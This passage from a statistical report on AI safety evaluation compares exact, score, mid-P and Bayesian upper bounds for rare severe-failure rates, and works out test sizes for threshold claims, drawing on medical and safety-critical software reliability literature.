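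At the upper end, the score test's error depends on the confidence level. When a large test has no failures, the error is e^(−z²), which is 19% at the nominal 10% level, 6.7% at 5%, 2.1% at 2.5% and 0.4% at 1%. The score test is therefore too lenient at the 10% and 5% levels and stricter than necessary at 2.5% and 1%. As the number of failures grows, the exact bound minus the score bound approaches (4 − z²)/6 failures, which is zero when z is 2. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Wilson interval is close to the exact one because its z is 1.96. For zero, one and two failures, the Wilson upper bounds are 3.84, 5.66 and 7.29, and the exact ones are 3.69, 5.57 and 7.22.

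In very small tests, the Wilson interval's coverage can fall below the stated level. If an agent fails 6% of the time, the two-sided 95% interval from three runs includes the true rate only when all three succeed, which happens 83% of the time. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on evaluating agents that operate computers, recommends the Wilson interval and describes its coverage as near the stated level even with three runs, but that is not true at every failure rate.

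The one-sided bound also becomes less reliable, and here the error favours the developer. Three runs without a failure give a 95% Wilson upper bound of 47%, but an agent with that failure rate would succeed three times in a row about 15% of the time, rather than the nominal 5%. The corresponding probability is 8% with 15 trials, the minimum for evalstats, and 7% with 100.

### Can a correction fix the remaining error?

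A continuity correction adds half a failure to the observed count before computing the score statistic, to allow for the gaps between whole numbers. The one-sided 95% bounds for zero, one and two failures become 3.64, 5.28 and 6.78, with actual error rates of 2.6%, 3.2% and 3.5%. The corrected test protects against false safety claims, but all three bounds are higher than the exact ones, so it is more cautious than the exact test it approximates. Gillibert and colleagues found a similar effect in two-sided Wilson intervals, where the correction made the upper end more conservative.

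Another correction adjusts the signed likelihood root. The statistician Ole Barndorff-Nielsen proposed the modified root, r*, in 1986. For a Poisson count it takes the form

r* = r + (1/r) × ln(W/r),

where r is the ordinary signed root and W is the log-scale Wald statistic, √x × ln(x/μ0). According to *Focused median bias reduction*, r* improves the normal approximation from first to third order, which means that its error shrinks much faster as the sample grows.

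The correction improves the bound modestly for very small counts. The bound rises from 3.65 to 3.98 for one failure and from 5.30 to 5.59 for two, which leaves errors of about 9% and 8%. The correction is most needed when there are no failures, but it fails there because W is zero and the formula requires the logarithm of zero.

If we add half a failure to the count and then apply r*, the bounds at zero, one and two failures are 3.10, 4.81 and 6.34, slightly above the exact values of 3.00, 4.74 and 6.30. For a single failure rate, though, a computer can find the exact bound just as easily.

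### Choosing a test for a threshold claim

For regression models in general, Yee recommends likelihood-ratio tests first, then Wald tests with the standard error computed at the null value, and score tests last. For a threshold claim with very few failures, the score test should come first.

On the log-odds scale, a Wald test is still unusable with no failures, even if its standard error is computed at the null value. The estimate is infinitely far from the threshold and the standard error is finite, so the test rejects every threshold, however few trials were run.

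Yee cautions that the score test is less intuitive and may be inconsistent, meaning it can fail to reject a false null hypothesis even with unlimited data. That cannot happen with a single failure rate, because if the true rate is below the threshold, the score statistic moves towards minus infinity as trials accumulate.

In the likelihood-ratio, score and exact tests, fewer failures always count as stronger evidence that the rate is low. Of the three, only the exact test keeps the chance of a false claim at or below 5% for every threshold and number of trials. The score test is a good quick check when there are many trials. In the running example, the score and exact tests both support the claim of "below 1%" with 0 to 12 failures. The likelihood-ratio test also supports it with 13, which raises the chance of a false claim to 6.5% for a model whose true failure rate is exactly 1%.

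Exact intervals are wider than Wilson intervals, as supporters of the Wilson interval say, but the difference is small. With no failures in a large test, the exact bound is about 11% higher than the score bound. Gillibert and colleagues, who prefer a less conservative method for most purposes, recommend Clopper–Pearson for comparing an observed proportion with a fixed reference value in a tightly controlled or regulated setting. A developer who sets a threshold before testing and then claims to have met it makes this kind of comparison.

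## What do exact and Bayesian bounds guarantee?

This report has so far compared other methods with the Clopper–Pearson bound because a developer who uses it makes a false claim at most 5% of the time, whatever the true failure rate. This guarantee follows directly from how the bound is constructed, but it also makes the bound higher than those of most other methods.

### Solving for the bound

After k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the rate p at which the probability of k or fewer failures equals 5%. In binomial terms, it solves

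Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing over i = 0 to k.

With one failure in 2,000 trials, the equation is (1 − p)^2000 + 2000p(1 − p)^1999 = 0.05, which gives p = 0.24%. For k failures in n trials, software usually finds the same number as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1, with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

The guarantee holds because the bound for a given failure count lies below the true rate only if, at that rate, the test had less than a 5% chance of producing that many failures or fewer. If K is the highest such count, the developer's bound is too low exactly when the test produces K failures or fewer, which happens less than 5% of the time. The argument uses no approximation and works for any number of trials, provided that the failure count follows the binomial distribution.

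With no failures, the equation becomes (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The rule is close to the exact bound even for short tests. After 30 trials without a failure, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%. The rule's bound is always slightly higher, so using it never makes a developer's claim easier to support.

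### Using and misusing the rule of three

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule of three to doctors' attention in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). An established contrast agent is known to cause a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients reacted. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the absence of reactions is little reason to think the new one is safer.

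Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. They called 3/n the "maximum risk", which is too strong, because a procedure with a true complication rate of 4/n would still produce no complications in n patients 1.8% of the time.

The rule of three also bounds the average number of failures, not the number that will occur in a future test. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise earlier writers for treating three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in future data. If a model's true rate were 3/n, another n trials would produce more than three failures 35% of the time. After a large test with no failures, a Bayesian calculation that starts with every rate equally likely gives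 a 6% chance of more than three failures in a second test of the same size, so a 95% limit on the future count would be four.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the rule's pessimism compounds when analysts combine several probabilities. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts in each of ten equally weighted harm categories and sees no failures. The bound for each category is 0.3%, and so is the average of the ten bounds. But pooling all 10,000 prompts gives a bound of 0.03% on the average rate. The developer should calculate a bound directly for the quantity in the claim instead of combining the category bounds.

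### Three or 3.7?

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. If n trials produce no failures, the interval's upper end is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which is about 3.7/n. The one-sided 95% bound is about 3.0/n. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) gives both figures.

The 3/n and 3.7/n limits are both correct, but 3/n is a one-sided 95% bound and 3.7/n is a one-sided 97.5% bound. A developer should choose between them before the test. If a developer normally reports the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval but switches to 3/n after seeing no failures, the chance of error rises from 2.5% to 5% in the case where the switch matters.

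*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses the two-sided version, and keeps the 2.5% tail even when there are no harmful outputs. Its failure rate covers only responses sampled from a model to a single fixed prompt, such as a request for the ingredients of an explosive. Each response is one trial, and in most of the experiments it counts as harmful if it contains a word from a short list. When no responses were harmful, the upper limits ranged from about 4% to 28%. They were this high because each test was limited to 1,000 generated tokens. A limit of 26.4% corresponds to 12 harmless responses, and a limit of 3.8% to about 95.

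The paper criticises Clopper–Pearson intervals on three grounds: the lower limit is zero when no harmful output appears, the limits hold only at the chosen confidence level, and they jump as the sample grows. The zero lower limit matters to someone who wants to prove that a model can cause harm, which is the purpose of the paper's own search method, but it does not weaken a claim that the rate is low. Any bound based on random sampling holds only at a chosen confidence level.

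The jumps in the limits are a reasonable response to new evidence. In the paper's example, the limits moved abruptly as four harmful responses appeared when the model sampled more randomly. If a developer's 2,000th trial is the first to fail, the one-sided bound rises from 0.15% to 0.24%. A more important restriction for a developer is that the result covers only one prompt. Even a very low bound for one prompt places no limit on the failure rate for another, and the paper leaves the extension to a population of prompts for future work.

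### Why exact bounds are conservative

Because failures come in whole numbers, the exact bound's error rate moves in steps and is usually below 5%.

The exact bound is lowest when there are no failures, and it then equals an expected count of 3.0. If the true expected count is under 3.0, the bound is therefore always above it. Just above 3.0, a record with no failures puts the bound too low, which happens 5% of the time. As the true count rises, such records become less common and the error rate falls to 0.9%. It jumps back to 5% at an expected count of 4.74, where a record with one failure also puts the bound too low.

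Many statisticians reduce this conservatism with the mid-P method, which Lancaster described in 1961. It counts only half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of more extreme ones. With no failures in n trials, the upper bound is the solution of ½(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is about 2.3/n. For one and two failures, the mid-P bounds are 4.11/n and 5.69/n, compared with 4.74/n and 6.30/n for the exact method.

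The table shows how often each 95% upper bound falls below the true rate in a large test.

| True expected count | Error rate, exact bound | Error rate, mid-P bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.4 | 0% | 9.1% |
| 3.1 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 4.2 | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The mid-P error rate varies around 5%, while the exact one stays below it. According to *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19*, mid-P intervals are designed to keep average coverage near the stated level without losing too much coverage in the worst case. For a one-sided bound, the worst case occurs when no failures are observed. The mid-P upper bound is then about 2.3 expected failures, but a model with a true expected count just above 2.3 has no failures 10% of the time, which is twice the stated error rate.

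The upper end of a two-sided 95% mid-P interval avoids this problem because it is a valid one-sided 95% bound. The method counts at least half the probability of every outcome, so the chance of k or fewer failures at that upper end is at most twice 2.5%, or 5%. When there are no failures, it equals the exact one-sided 95% bound, 3.0/n. A developer who already reports two-sided mid-P intervals can use their upper ends to support a threshold claim.

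### Right on average or right at every rate?

Many specialists advise against exact intervals, in a dispute over what "95%" should mean. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that methodological papers often judge these intervals too conservative, although practitioners still use them widely.

Agresti and Coull argue that most users think of the confidence level as average coverage over many problems, not as the lowest possible coverage. They averaged the coverage of two-sided 95% intervals over all true rates from 0% to 100%. With 15 trials, the average was 98.0% for the exact interval and 95.3% for the Wilson interval. With 100 trials, the averages were 96.5% and 95.1%. The Wilson interval's coverage was also closer to 95% than the exact interval's over more than 90% of that range.

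They ask whether it is better to guarantee at least 95% coverage and typically get 98% or 99%, or to accept narrower intervals whose coverage is usually close to 95% but sometimes below it. For most applications, they prefer the narrower intervals. Bowyer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language-model evaluations when they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. This advice is sound for a company comparing fifty models on a benchmark of ordinary questions, because the errors fall in both directions, no important decision depends on a single interval, and needlessly wide intervals hide real differences between the models.

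A threshold claim is different because it concerns one model with one true rate. If the method is wrong 10% of the time at that rate, its better performance on other models doesn't help the people who rely on the claim. Agresti and Coull point out that with 20 or more trials, the Wilson interval's coverage is below 90% over at most 1% of the range of possible rates. But nearly all models that a developer would call safe have failure rates in the lowest 1% of that range. Agresti and Coull also repeated the averaging with rates clustered around 10% and found similar results, but 10% is far above the thresholds for severe failures.

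Average coverage also depends on whether the true rates follow the distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues drew their true success rates uniformly between 0% and 100%, and their Bayesian interval assumed a uniform distribution too. When the two distributions match, a Bayesian 95% interval must have exactly 95% coverage on average. The interval's good result in that experiment therefore confirms that the arithmetic was right, but it couldn't have shown whether the assumption was a bad one. Bowyer and colleagues also ran the experiment with other distributions of true rates.

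Developers can also choose a method's worst case unintentionally. Suppose a developer plans to claim "below 0.1%" after a test with no failures, and wants to run as few trials as possible. Under the mid-P method, the shortest adequate test would produce 2.3 failures on average if the true rate were 0.1%. At that length, the method's error rate reaches 10%. Its lower error rates at other expected counts don't bring down the average, because developers who minimise trials don't choose those designs. The exact method's corresponding error rate is 5%.

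When a test finds no severe failures, the exact 95% bound is 30% higher than the mid-P 95% bound, so supporting the same claim takes 30% more trials. The extra trials are expensive if human experts must grade each transcript. A developer who cannot afford them can report an exact 90% bound, which is 2.3/n. This is the same number as the mid-P 95% bound, but it is labelled with the correct error rate.

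### How a prior changes the bound

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate is before the test. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each rate is after the test. A Bayesian 95% upper bound is the rate with 95% of the posterior probability below it.

Analysts usually choose a beta distribution as the prior because it makes the calculation simple. A beta prior with parameters a and b is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). After k failures in n trials, the posterior is also a beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. Winkler and colleagues interpret the prior as equivalent to having already seen a failures in a + b trials.

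The uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, has a and b equal to 1. If n trials produce no failures, its upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), or about 3/(n + 1). For any number of failures, the uniform-prior bound from n trials equals the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound from n + 1 trials with the same number of failures. With thousands of trials, the difference between the two bounds at the same n is negligible.

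Other priors that statisticians call noninformative give very different answers. The Jeffreys prior, with a and b equal to ½, is U-shaped, with peaks at 0% and 100%. The table compares several priors when no failures have been observed. The last column gives the probability of observing no failures if the true rate equalled the bound.

| Prior | 95% upper bound | Bound for 2,000 trials | Chance of no failures at the bound |
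|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, a = b = 1 | 3.0/n | 0.150% | 5% |
| Jeffreys, a = b = 0.5 | 1.9/n | 0.096% | 15% |
| a = b = 0.1 | 0.58/n | 0.029% | 56% |
| a and b approaching 0 | approaching 0 | approaching 0% | approaching 100% |

The limiting case in the last row treats all log-odds as equally plausible, which leads to certainty that the model never fails. Treating all rates as equally plausible gives a bound of 3/n instead. As with the Wald test, when no failures are observed, the answer depends on the choice of scale.

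The gap between the Jeffreys and uniform bounds narrows as the number of failures rises. The Jeffreys bound is 36% lower with no failures, 18% lower with one and 12% lower with two.

*A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2008) is about the choice of prior when there are no events. Their 2009 article shows that, among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform (Bayes–Laplace) prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three. Tuyl and colleagues support the uniform prior.

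Winkler and colleagues conclude instead that if several supposedly neutral priors give such different answers, none of them is neutral, and an analyst should use a prior that reflects actual knowledge. A symmetric prior puts half its probability on rates above 50%, which is absurd for a contrast agent that doctors are willing to use. It would be just as absurd for the severe failure rate of most released AI models.

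The suggested prior for the contrast agent has a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and gives a 95% probability that the new risk is below 0.75%. The fitted beta distribution has a = 0.042 and b = 27.96. With this prior, the upper bound after 167 patients without a reaction is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

Most of that sixteenfold reduction comes from the prior's extreme concentration near zero, which neither judgement specifies. Because its parameter a is so small, the beta prior puts half its probability on risks below about one in a billion. A doctor could hold both of the stated beliefs and still reject that implication. Anyone who reports an informative prior for a rare failure should therefore check its lower percentiles as well as its mean and upper limit.

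An informative prior with a = 1 is easier to interpret. After n trials with no failures, its bound is about 3/(n + b), the same as the exact bound after b additional clean trials. With b = 1,000, a developer who ran 2,000 clean trials could report a bound of 0.10% instead of 0.15%. Readers can then ask what evidence justifies counting 1,000 trials that nobody ran. Results from a closely related model might justify some of them, but the developer's general confidence would not.

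### What a posterior probability adds

After 2,000 trials with no severe failures, the exact bound and the Bayesian bound with a uniform prior are both 0.15%. Only the Bayesian bound means that, given the prior and the data, this model's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.15%. Most people want this statement, but it requires a prior.

Kaur separates the contribution of the data from that of the prior. If a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed record at 1% divided by its probability at 0.5%. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds gives the posterior odds. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful response, the ratio is 0.073. An evaluator who began with even odds would then give the 1% rate a probability of 7%, while one who began with odds of nine to one in its favour would give it 40%.

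If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean record has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who gave the higher rate a 50% probability before the test would lower that probability only to 43%.

A regulator can also use a posterior probability directly in a decision. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should then permit release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. A 95% confidence bound cannot be used this way, because it does not give the probability that the model is unsafe.

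Winkler and colleagues show how using a bound as an estimate can go wrong. One of them, James Smith, had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder she tested positive for affected about one baby in 250,000, so the family needed to know how likely a false positive was.

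The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% on the false-positive rate, which implies a probability of about 2% that the baby had the disorder. Medical experts helped the family choose a prior equivalent to one false positive in 1,000 tests. Combined with the screening data, this prior gives an average false-positive rate of one in 14,000 and a probability of disease of about 5%. Using the upper bound avoided overstating the test's accuracy but understated the danger to the child. Using the observed rate of zero would have been worse, since it implies that every positive result is correct.

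They conclude that analysts should be candid instead of conservative, and report the whole posterior distribution. This is good advice when the reader will use the rate in a further calculation. It is less suitable when the developer chooses the prior and benefits from a low result. The exact bound is useful in that case because it requires no prior.

### The worst prior that fits a stated belief

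Engineers who assess safety-critical software have tried to combine the two approaches through conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The analyst then finds which prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the idea in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), partly in response to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its protection software was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so the regulators accepted one in 1,000 after a review of the whole plant's safety case. Nobody stated how confident they had to be in either number.

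Suppose an assessor is willing to say only that the failure rate is at most y with probability 1 − x. For the chance that the next demand fails, the worst prior puts probability 1 − x on exactly y and the remaining x on a rate of 100%. The chance of failure is then

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

In this result, small doubts account for most of the failure probability. An assessor who believes that the rate is below 0.01% must be 99.91% sure of it to claim a failure probability of 0.1%.

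Testing soon helps, because software that always fails would fail the first demand. After n demands without a failure, the worst prior assigns probability 1 − x to a failure rate of y and probability x to some higher rate z. The analyst picks the z that maximizes the posterior chance of failure. That rate is high enough to be harmful but low enough that the software could plausibly have passed the test. The table gives the results for y = 0.05%.

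| Clean demands | 90% sure that the rate is at most y | 99% sure | 90% sure, including a 50% chance that the rate is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% | 0.40% |
| 100 | 0.089% | 0.054% | 0.061% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% | 0.019% |

In the first two columns of results, the failure probability never falls below 0.05%, however long the test. The assessor has not specified how the probability is spread between zero and y, so the worst prior has all of it at y. In the last column, the failure probability can fall below 0.05% because the assessor also believes that the software may be perfect, and each demand without a failure makes that more likely.

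Bishop and colleagues think an expert might reasonably believe a system is perfect if it has a simple function, a simple design and some formal proof of correctness. That reasoning does not carry over easily to language models, which are neither simple nor formally verified. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* notes that their probability of harmful output is rarely exactly zero, because they generate text by random sampling. An evaluator would instead have to defend a specific belief about very low failure rates, and Bishop and colleagues consider such rates much harder for experts to judge.

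Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much an ordinary prior contributes to a reliability claim. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99% probability that the next 46 will also be failure-free. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of failure rates and assumed the least favourable distribution within each range. The same claim then required between 39,294 and 46,861 failure-free demands, depending on the ranges. Two other claims that also needed 4,602 under the uniform prior required up to 51,882. The smooth shape of the uniform prior had therefore supplied roughly nine-tenths of the evidence needed in the worst case.

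A single failure can make the method's guarantee useless. Salako and Muhammad discuss earlier work by Strigini and Povyakalo, in which the assessor states only a probability that the software is perfect. A failure rules out perfection, and the stated belief then allows a true failure rate close to 100%. The guaranteed probability of future success therefore falls to zero, however many demands succeeded. To avoid this, the assessor must also have grounds for believing that the software is very reliable even if it is imperfect.

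No single prior is the worst for every question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that an analyst who uses the worst prior for one quantity to calculate another will be unjustifiably optimistic. This is because some other permitted prior gives a less favourable answer whenever the chosen prior is not the worst for the question.

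A threshold claim therefore needs its own calculation. Suppose a developer sees no failures in 2,000 trials and claims a rate below 0.2%, and an assessor's only prior belief is a 50% probability that the rate is at most 0.05%. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts half its probability at 0.05% and half at the threshold. The probability of seeing no failures is 37% at the lower rate and 1.8% at the threshold, so the posterior probability that the claim is true is at least 95%. If the assessor's prior probability were 10% instead of 50%, the guaranteed minimum would be 69%. An assessor who stated no prior belief could guarantee nothing, because the worst prior would put all its probability at the threshold. The exact test gives a p-value of 1.8% in all three cases.

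## How many trials does a threshold claim need?

Before testing starts, a developer can also set the exact bound equal to the threshold and solve for the number of trials.

### Test plans from the exact bound

If the developer will make the claim only after a test with no failures, (1 − p0)^n must be at most 0.05. The number of trials is therefore

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p0),

rounded up. This gives 299 trials for a threshold of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The expected count at the threshold is about 3.0 in each case, so a threshold ten times lower needs ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% costs much less, because the expected count only has to rise to 4.6.

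A plan that tolerates one failure needs enough trials that a model failing at the threshold rate would be expected to fail 4.74 times, or about 4,740 trials at a threshold of 0.1%. The table shows several plans for that threshold and how often a good model would pass them.

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.05% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
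| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% | over 99% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | practically 100% |

Every plan passes a model whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold no more than 5% of the time. The plans differ in how often they pass models with rates below the threshold. The no-failure plan needs the fewest trials, but it rejects 78% of models whose true rate is half the threshold. To pass it 90% of the time, a model needs a true rate of about 1/28 of the threshold.

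The best plan therefore depends on how safe the developer expects the model to be. If its predecessor's failure rate was about a tenth of the threshold, allowing one failure is worth the extra trials, since 58% more trials raise the chance of passing from 74% to 92%. If the model's failure rate is probably only half the threshold, the developer needs more than six times as many trials as the no-failure plan to have an 80% chance of passing.

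### Fixing the plan in advance

Suppose a developer plans 2,995 trials with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,740 trials with one failure allowed. Each plan has a 5% error rate by itself, but a model exactly at the threshold now has two chances to pass. It passes the first plan 5% of the time. Another 2.6% of the time, it fails once in the first 2,995 trials and never in the rest, so the true error rate is 7.6%. A second extension, to 6,300 trials with two failures allowed, raises the error rate to 9.4%. With unlimited extensions, a model exactly at the threshold would eventually pass.

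Repeating the whole test until a run has no severe failures is worse. A model at the threshold has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts at the 2,995-trial plan.

Extensions are legitimate if the developer writes them into the plan beforehand and compensates for them with extra trials. For example, a developer could plan to make the claim after 3,690 trials with no failures or, if there is exactly one failure by then, after 5,000 trials with no more, for a total error rate of 5%. A developer can also stop early once the failures exceed the allowed number, because the model can no longer pass.

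Retraining the model after a failure produces a different model from the one the earlier trials tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a repair may introduce a new fault and make a program less reliable than before. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except a long run without failures afterwards. A cautious developer would therefore restart the count of trials at zero.

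### How eight test suites compare

Kaur compared eight widely used test suites with requirements like these. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would show no failures 59% of the time on AdvBench, 73% on StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and 12% on SafetyBench, the largest suite (2,100 prompts). None of the eight could support a claim of "below 0.1%", even with no failures. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a claim of "below 1%".

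Testers comparing two models have a 15% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 250 prompts per model, and a 59% chance with 2,100. Kaur estimates that testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance.

The audit takes only the number of prompts from each suite and assumes the failure rates. Two of the suites do not measure harmful output. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check for needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur acknowledges this and says the figures are not a ranking of the suites' quality. They are better read as results for any test of the same size.

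### How much should a clean record change our minds?

Kaur also uses the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a clean record changes the odds that a model is unsafe, to plan tests. If an unsafe model fails at a rate p and an acceptable one at r × p, where r is between 0 and 1, the ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

Kaur sets r at 0.5, so the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one, and calculates how many clean trials each shift in the odds requires:

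| Odds of the unsafe rate divided by | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Whether one failure counts against a model depends on which failure rates are being compared. Exactly one failure in 520 trials divides the odds of a 1% rate, compared with 0.5%, by about seven, because a model with a 1% rate would usually have failed more often. The same result multiplies the odds of a 0.1% rate, compared with 0.05%, by about 1.5.

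Kaur's release rule for regulators also determines how long the test must be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as costly as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and the odds before the test that the model is unsafe are O, the likelihood ratio must be at most

1 / (L × O).

With L at 100 and even starting odds, this is 0.01, and reaching it takes the numbers of trials in the table's last row. Starting odds of nine to one that the model is unsafe would raise the requirement at 1% from 915 trials to about 1,350. If those odds were 1 to 100, the rule would permit release without any test. The regulator and the developer therefore need to agree on the starting odds, or at least argue about them openly, before they can use the formula to settle a disagreement.

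Finally, Kaur assumes that no evaluator can run more than some number N of independent trials. If the required likelihood ratio is τ, a clean record can be strong enough only when the unsafe rate is above roughly

−ln(τ) / (N × (1 − r)).

With N at 100,000, r at 0.5 and τ at 0.5, the limit is 0.0014%, or about one in 72,000. Below that rate, even 100,000 trials without a failure would not halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks to test for failures this rare and rely on other evidence.

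### How much depends on the assumptions?

The number of trials needed depends heavily on the ratio r. To cut the odds that a model's failure rate is 0.1% by a factor of ten, a developer needs about 2,300 clean trials if the acceptable model never fails, 4,600 if it fails half as often as the unsafe one, and 23,000 if it fails 90% as often. Kaur set r to one half because safety reports often claim a 50% improvement. That suits a comparison between versions, but a threshold claim doesn't include a failure rate for the acceptable model.

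When r is zero, the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − p)^n, which is the exact test's p-value for a clean record. A record of 2,995 clean trials therefore divides the odds of a 0.1% rate against a zero rate by 20, but divides its odds against a 0.05% rate by only about 4.5. The record rules out the 0.1% threshold at the 5% level either way, but it gives much weaker grounds for choosing between the threshold and a rate just below it.

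The decision rule also fits poorly when r is one half. It counts releasing a model that fails 1% of the time as a serious mistake and releasing one that fails 0.5% of the time as no mistake, although the second would cause about half as much harm. The rule makes more sense when the acceptable rate is a small fraction of the unsafe one.

The limit of one in 72,000 applies when the test only has to halve the odds. The regulator wants the odds divided by 100, which 100,000 trials could achieve only if the unsafe rate were above 0.0092%, nearly seven times that limit. Under the exact test, 100,000 trials without a severe failure rule out rates of 0.003% and above.

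Kaur assumes a ceiling of 100,000 trials because of cost, but does not derive it from any budget. Lumen-bench, the study of unethical workplace requests, ran 194,400 cases in all. A company with automatic grading could run millions of trials on one model, and each tenfold increase would lower the limit tenfold. The ceiling looks generous if humans do the grading, since 100,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. Writing that many independent prompts for a narrow type of harm may be harder still.

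A more revealing test can also get around the limit. In Kaur's example, an expert attack succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails on a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. An attack that succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones is much less useful, since its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These percentages are invented, and a developer needs reference models already known to be unsafe or acceptable to measure the real ones. The attack helps to classify the model as safe or unsafe, but it does not give the failure rate in ordinary use. Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), estimate that rate with up to 156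 times fewer runs by concentrating on inputs likely to cause failures.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers reached similar limits decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

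Even that test would be too short. Testers choose the number of copies and the number of failures at which to stop to limit the chances of rejecting a good system and of accepting a bad one. If they stop at the first failure, both chances remain very high.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a program receives one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure drops to 16 days. Language models have a similar advantage over flight software because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking answers is often the main expense in testing language models for severe failures.

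According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an observer has no prior knowledge and a program has run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for the same time again before its first failure. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing. By the same calculation, a model that has completed 2,995 trials without a failure has about a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 2,995.

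Any confidence that testing does not provide has to come from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini find that an assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe before testing that the system will achieve the million hours. A developer's track record could support that belief, but it is usually short. If all of a developer's n earlier products met the requirement and we start with no opinion about the development method, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give a probability of about 92%, which is far too low for a flight-control system.

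According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but acknowledges that such testing can rarely demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Driverless cars

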